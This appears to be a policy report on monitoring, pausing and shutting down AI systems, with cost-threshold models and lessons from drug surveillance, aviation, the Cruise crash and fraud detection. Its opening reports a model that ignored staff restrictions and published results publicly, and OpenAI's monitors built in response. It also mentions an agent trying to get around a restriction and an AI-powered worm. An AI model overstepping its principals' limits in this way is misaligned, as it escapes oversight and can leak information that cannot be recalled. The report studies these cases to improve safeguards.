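In 2026, OpenAI also took one of its models offline. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When staff began using it, it sometimes ignored their restrictions. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only in the company's internal chat.

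OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as well as each step. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

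OpenAI did not publish the length of the pause or an estimate of its cost. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee saying that taking down a "well loved system" slowed the company's own work. thezvi approves of the pause but objects that the model apparently still attempts forbidden actions, and that OpenAI mostly improved its ability to catch them. The objection is reasonable because, unless the company fixes the cause, a pause prevents harm only while it lasts, as OpenAI found when it resumed its hacking tests in July.

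The new monitor can also pause a single session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. A false alarm delays one person by a few minutes, so the company can tolerate many more of them than if each one took the model offline.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed using automatic pauses in training as well. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend a system that pages an on-call employee and pauses the affected run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. Training is an easier place to start because a false alarm mostly disrupts the developer, but that disruption can still be large. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run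 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### When to stop

A simple rule compares the expected harm from continuing with the cost of stopping. Stop the system if

*probability that the alarm is real × harm per day > cost per day of being offline*

Suppose a real fault would do $5 million of harm a day, and a shutdown would cost users and the company $1 million a day in lost service. Stopping the system is cheaper on average if the probability that the alarm is real is above 20% ($1 million / $5 million). Otherwise, it is better to keep the system running while staff investigate.

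The cost of being offline should include only what people lose by switching to the best substitute. If an older model could do half the work, the cost would fall to $500,000 a day and the threshold to 10%. A company that keeps an older model ready can therefore stop the newer one on weaker evidence.

Low precision makes automatic shutdown very disruptive. The two-stage monitor in section 3 raised about 108 flags a day, of which 7.5% were correct, well below the 20% needed for a single flag to justify a shutdown in this example. If each flag closed the whole service for an hour, the service would almost never be open. If each flag paused only the session that caused it, about 100 harmless sessions a day would stop for an hour, in a system that handles 10 million interactions.

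A partial stop can also be the best response to a fault that affects many users. Suppose that removing one tool would prevent 80% of the $5 million of daily harm and cost $50,000 a day. The table shows the expected daily cost of each option, including any harm that continues:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Keep running | Remove the tool | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $60,000 | $1 million |
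| 10% | $500,000 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $550,000 | $1 million |
| 99% | $4.95 million | $1.04 million | $1 million |

Removing the tool is the cheapest option whenever the chance is between 1.25% and 95%. Without that option, the company would have to choose between a shutdown that is probably unnecessary and a serious risk of harm. But staff can only use it if they know which tool is responsible. Early in an incident they often don't, so a broader stop may be the only one they can trust.

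The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an agent could do $5 million of damage within the next hour, a one-hour pause costing about $42,000 would be worthwhile at any chance of a real problem above 0.8%. A short automatic pause can therefore make sense on evidence far too weak to justify a long shutdown, provided someone reviews the alarm quickly. If nobody is available at night, the same pause might last until morning and cost ten times as much.

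The decision-maker may not count all of the costs. A company that expects to pay for only 20% of the harm would count $1 million of the $5 million. If it bore the whole cost of being offline, its threshold for stopping would rise to 100%, so it would not stop even if it were almost certain the alarm was real. A government has the opposite problem, because officials may be blamed for an attack but do not pay for the work that users lose. This may have made it easier to order the June withdrawal, although the government may also have feared a much larger harm than the public evidence suggests.

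### Where a fast stop cannot help

Some harm is done before anyone could receive a report. On 1 August 2012, the US trading company Knight Capital lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes because staff had mistakenly installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth began running old code that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The software was not AI, but like an AI system, it could act faster than people could follow.

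Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. An automatic limit that halted trading after five minutes might have kept the loss to around $50 million. OpenAI's one-hour target for a pause would have been too slow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A hurried rollback can also do harm if nobody yet understands the fault. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

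Information is hard to take back once an AI system has published it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its internal model had published, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm, but if the model had published patient records or a password, stopping it would not have removed the copies.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because a developer can't enforce most restrictions on copies that other people run. The developer can stop offering the download, and a cloud company can close an account that runs a copy for harmful purposes, but copies on private machines keep working. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that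 publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer couldn't turn it off.

For some customers, this is an advantage. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the Fable 5 withdrawal and Anthropic's own restrictions are leading businesses and governments to seek AI that nobody else can switch off. If so, an unnecessary shutdown has a drawback that the stopping rule leaves out, because it pushes users towards systems that are much harder to stop in a real emergency. It is unclear how many have switched to such systems.

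An AI system is harder to shut down safely once other services depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either system. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies use could break their systems and might lead to deaths.

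The stopping rule becomes harder to satisfy as this dependence grows. If being offline cost $6 million a day and a real fault did $5 million of harm, a full shutdown would not be worthwhile even if the company were certain the alarm was real. The company would need a narrower stop, or customers would need a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on substitutes in advance and using contracts that include the right to restrict access.

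They also suggest keeping a list of critical customers who can stay connected when others lose access. This is risky if attackers can take over those customers' accounts. For this reason, a company in another of their scenarios cuts off its approved customers too, and moves the critical ones to weaker models or human operators.

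## What do medicine, transport and fraud control show?

AI agents are too new for anyone to have compared the two approaches over many years. Drug regulators, airlines and auditors have used both for decades, and some have measured how much harm each one detects.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Rare but serious reactions are often nearly impossible to detect before a product is licensed, as Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues note in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. Regulators therefore depend on what they learn afterwards. In the United States, drug manufacturers must report suspected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily.

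Most adverse drug reactions never reach such a system. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was 85%.

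Even life-threatening drug reactions may go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin peels away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national programme. Staff at one Australian centre had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so local habits seem to matter a great deal. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that reporting depends strongly on what health professionals know and think about it.

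But a regulator doesn't need a report of every case. Four per cent of 674 is about 27 reports, which could be enough if the condition is rare and doctors suspect the same drug each time. Under-reporting does much more damage when the harm is common even without the drug, because a few extra reports then don't stand out.

An agency can also receive more reports than its staff can investigate, even if it misses most of the harm. Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency* reports that the FDA's database received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, or about 6,300 a day.

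### A painkiller and a vaccine

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, shows how incident reports can miss a harm. It went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. NEJM Journal Watch attributes the withdrawal to a clinical trial that found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken the drug for over 18 months. Heart attacks are common among older people, who are also the most likely to take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack after a year on rofecoxib had little reason to blame the drug.

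Routine health data could probably have revealed the problem sooner. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) analysed old insurance claims from nine US health plans as if they were arriving in real time. They tested five drugs with known harms, including rofecoxib, and two controls where they expected no harm. The method raised an alarm for four of the five drugs, after 13 to 39 months, and for neither control. Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months, so an alarm in that range would have come two to four years before its withdrawal.

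The method they used is called sequential testing. If an analyst applied an ordinary statistical test every month, random variation would eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential testing allows for the repeated looks by using a stricter threshold. In its simplest form, if the analyst expects *μ* cases by a given date and sees a larger number *c*, the score is

*c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)*

The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold, typically around 3 to 4, set to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%. If 20 heart attacks were expected, 28 would score only 1.4. It would take about 35, which scores 4.6, to set off the alarm.

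This was a retrospective test, and the researchers already knew which harms to look for. A trial in 2000 had found more cardiovascular events with rofecoxib than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected the heart. An alarm from insurance data might not have settled the matter either, because they could have made the same argument again. As with OpenAI's alert in June 2026, much of the delay came after someone had seen a warning.

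The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield is the best counterexample. US regulators licensed it in August 1998, and by early July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the extra risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

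| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bowel blockage in infants | Heart attack and stroke in adults |
| Timing | Mostly within a week of a dose | Clear in the trial after 18 months of use |
| How common without the product | Rare | Common |
| What raised the alarm | 15 voluntary reports | Clinical trials |
| Time from sale to suspension or withdrawal | About 11 months | More than 5 years |

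Reports worked because the harm was rare and easy to recognise, and because it closely followed the dose. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of vaccination. Doctors also knew to look for it, because trials before licensing had found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Still, the reports alone did not prove that the vaccine was dangerous. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after one of the 1.5 million doses given, and the number reported was no higher. But it was worrying because the agency knew that many cases go unreported. Early results from studies of patients' health records in California and Minnesota also pointed to a higher risk, helping to answer the question that the reports had quickly raised.

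A deleted database resembles the vaccine case, since the owner notices at once and can identify the cause. A chatbot that slightly worsens many people's decisions is more like rofecoxib, because the harm is hard to recognize in any single case.

### What Sentinel costs and finds

The FDA now runs an active surveillance system called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records, run the same analysis program sent by the operations centre, and return only summary results. By April 2024, the main database covered 128.7 million people with current records, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

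Harvard Medical School describes the contract to run the system from 2019 as worth up to $220 million over five years. HigherGov's government contract listing, *75F40119D10037*, shows that the FDA later extended the contract by a year and raised the ceiling to $275 million. By July 2024 the agency had committed about $210 million, which is roughly $43 million a year, or 34 cents for each person with current records. The contract doesn't cover the FDA's own staff time.

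Sentinel's results look modest for its cost. MedShadow, a health website, reports a critique by the news outlet STAT, which found that Sentinel cost $207 million in its first ten years and led to new labels for only two drugs. It has done more since. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, lists 784 analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes, four safety warnings and one product withdrawal.

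Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal. At $43 million a year, that is about $26 million per action. This measure is crude because the money also paid for research on new methods and studies of COVID-19. In 17 other studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. Those results are also valuable, since a false alarm about a useful drug can lead patients to stop taking it.

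Sentinel has been most useful for checking suspicions that came from elsewhere. FDA staff found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. They used Sentinel to study how often this happened in children, and then added a warning to all beta-blockers. A pregnancy registry suggested that two drugs for sleep disorders might cause heart defects in babies, but Sentinel found no such link.

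Sentinel has had less success at finding harms that nobody suspected. Since 2022, the FDA has used it to scan for any unexpected harm from a drug, though the early trials left out cancer and pregnancy. By December 2025, it had scanned eight products. Most alerts matched known side effects, such as nausea with the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide. Two led to formal investigations, both of which the FDA closed early. Eight products are too few to show that the approach doesn't work, but AI companies that want a monitor to find unfamiliar kinds of harm should probably expect similar difficulty.

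Sentinel also cannot answer many questions. The FDA told drug companies that most of these gaps come from limits in insurance claims and in its methods. A claim shows that a doctor billed for a visit, but often not how ill the patient was.

Health data have also helped end a monitoring programme. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so the FDA required doctors and pharmacies to document regular blood tests. Sentinel supplied data on how many patients had the tests and how many developed low counts. Outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, and the FDA dropped the requirement in June 2025. The agency expects this to make the drug easier to get. Few AI companies seem to have said what evidence would lead them to remove a monitor.

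### AI in medical devices

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found fewer than a thousand reports for devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products.

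Such a low number is weak evidence of safety. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor may never learn that the software was wrong. Reports also leave out important details. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and found that about a third contained too little information to tell whether the AI had contributed to the problem.

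In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that devices need the closest attention early on, although a recall may concern a cable or a label rather than the AI.

A hospital can also monitor a model directly, but it often has to wait to learn whether a prediction was right. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor meant to avoid this delay. The study used the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. The monitor compared incoming patient data with older data, so it did not need to know who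 had died. It detected harmful changes, such as shifts in the mix of patients. Retraining the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Changes in the data do not always matter, and a model can get worse for other reasons. Measured accuracy can also mislead. If a model correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating and a doctor saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. An AI company would have the same difficulty judging a monitor that blocks actions, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

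### Pilots' reports and flight data

Aviation combines the two approaches more closely than medicine does. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not learn who sent a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake in time can generally avoid a suspension for it, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Gailmard and colleagues credit the protection with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

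A crash near Washington in December 1974 led to the system. A TWA crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

Airlines also routinely use software to search flight-recorder data from ordinary flights for events such as a landing approach that is too fast or too steep. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, found that about 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable in this way and that crews abandoned only about 3% of those, although airline rules generally required them to do so. Few of the crews who landed anyway would have thought they had anything to report.

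Flight data show how often something happens, and a pilot's report can explain why. For example, software might find that many crews approach one runway too fast, and a report might reveal that controllers keep asking them to hurry. Similarly, a log might show that an AI agent repeatedly tried to get around a restriction, and an employee might explain that a confusing instruction led it to do so.

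It is hard to say how much either method has contributed to aviation's safety record, because accident rates fell over the same decades in which airlines bought better aircraft, trained crews in simulators and installed collision warnings. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, write that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. Investigations probably help most where someone has the money and authority to act on the findings.

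### Driverless cars and the Cruise crash

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It at first gave them one day to report a serious crash, then extended this to five days in 2025. Gailmard and colleagues say the reports help the regulator identify faulty software and issue recalls quickly.

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so its crash counts alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. AI incident databases have the same problem because they don't record how much the systems are used. Better-equipped vehicles also detect more crashes and transmit data about them. Some companies, such as Waymo, publish their mileage, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

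On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise learned of the dragging within hours because the car had recorded it, but the company left it out of its report to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played a video of the crash in those meetings but did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later.

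Detection was fast, and the state ordered the stop quickly once it had the facts. Nearly all of the delay came from what Cruise chose to tell the state. A tight deadline did not help, because Cruise met it with an incomplete report. Giving the state access to the car's full recording on the first day would have helped much more.

Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. Losing its permits cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that can suspend a permit has much more power over a company than one that can only impose the modest fines in New York's AI law.

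More monitoring before the crash would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar outcome would occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. But the company could fix the fault quickly, and did so in November by recalling 950 vehicles for a software update.

### Why fraud figures are hard to interpret

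The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds that employees and managers commit against their own organisations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases with a median loss of $145,000. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. Automated monitoring of transactions uncovered about 5%.

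Many of the organisations had no automated monitoring, which may partly explain why these figures seem to favour reports. If half of them used a method that caught a tenth of the fraud there, it would account for 5% of all cases. The survey also leaves out undiscovered fraud.

The survey also found that organisations that proactively analysed their data, a form of monitoring, had median losses at least 50% lower than those that did not, and their frauds ended sooner. It found much the same for organisations with hotlines for tips. Careful organisations tend to have both, along with better bookkeeping and more audits, so the survey can't show which of these, if any, reduced the losses.

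Comparing losses by how each fraud was detected is even more misleading. Suppose every fraud costs $10,000 a month. Monitoring catches the simple ones after 3 months, at a loss of $30,000 each, and tips reveal the complicated ones after 15 months, at a loss of $150,000 each. If a bookkeeper would have noticed the simple ones after 4 months anyway, monitoring saves only $10,000 on each, even though the difference in losses is $120,000.

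Comparing AI incidents found by monitors with those found by users would have the same problem, so the cost model counts only the reduction in detection lag.

### What carries over to AI

In all of these fields, people are good at reporting harm that is sudden, unusual and easy to trace, while routine data are better for detecting harm that looks like ordinary bad luck. The same is probably true of AI systems. If trained doctors fail to report most drug reactions, users of AI systems probably leave a lot of harm unreported too, even if a feedback button makes reporting easier.

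A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so a regulator can collect evidence for years. AI companies may replace a model within months, so an alarm after 13 months might concern a version that nobody uses any more. But a popular AI system handles so many conversations that a company could collect as much data in a day as a health plan does in years. The company would have to correct for repeated testing, as Brown and colleagues did, because a separate test at the usual 5% level on each day's traffic would produce about 18 false alarms a year from a system with nothing wrong.

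Drug surveillance also has no equivalent of a blocking monitor, because it finds a pattern only after many patients have taken the drug. Closer comparisons for AI agents are bank software that declines a suspicious card payment and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots to climb. AI companies can, however, withdraw a hosted model within hours, whereas a recalled drug may stay in people's homes.

The most important difference may be who holds the data. An insurance record shows both that a patient took a drug and that the patient later had a heart attack, even if nobody connected the two. An AI developer's records show what the system said or did, but usually not what happened to the person afterwards. A hospital, an employer or a bank may have that information, but none of them knows what the AI system said.

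Stein and Dunlop argue that companies withhold usage data partly because of competition and privacy concerns. They point out that card companies already give anonymised payment data to Britain's statistics office. A regulator could also borrow from Sentinel by sending every developer the same question and receiving only totals. These could show, for example, how widely people use AI for medical advice. To find out whether the advice harmed anyone, the regulator would need to link those conversations to health records, which would be far more intrusive than anything Sentinel does now.
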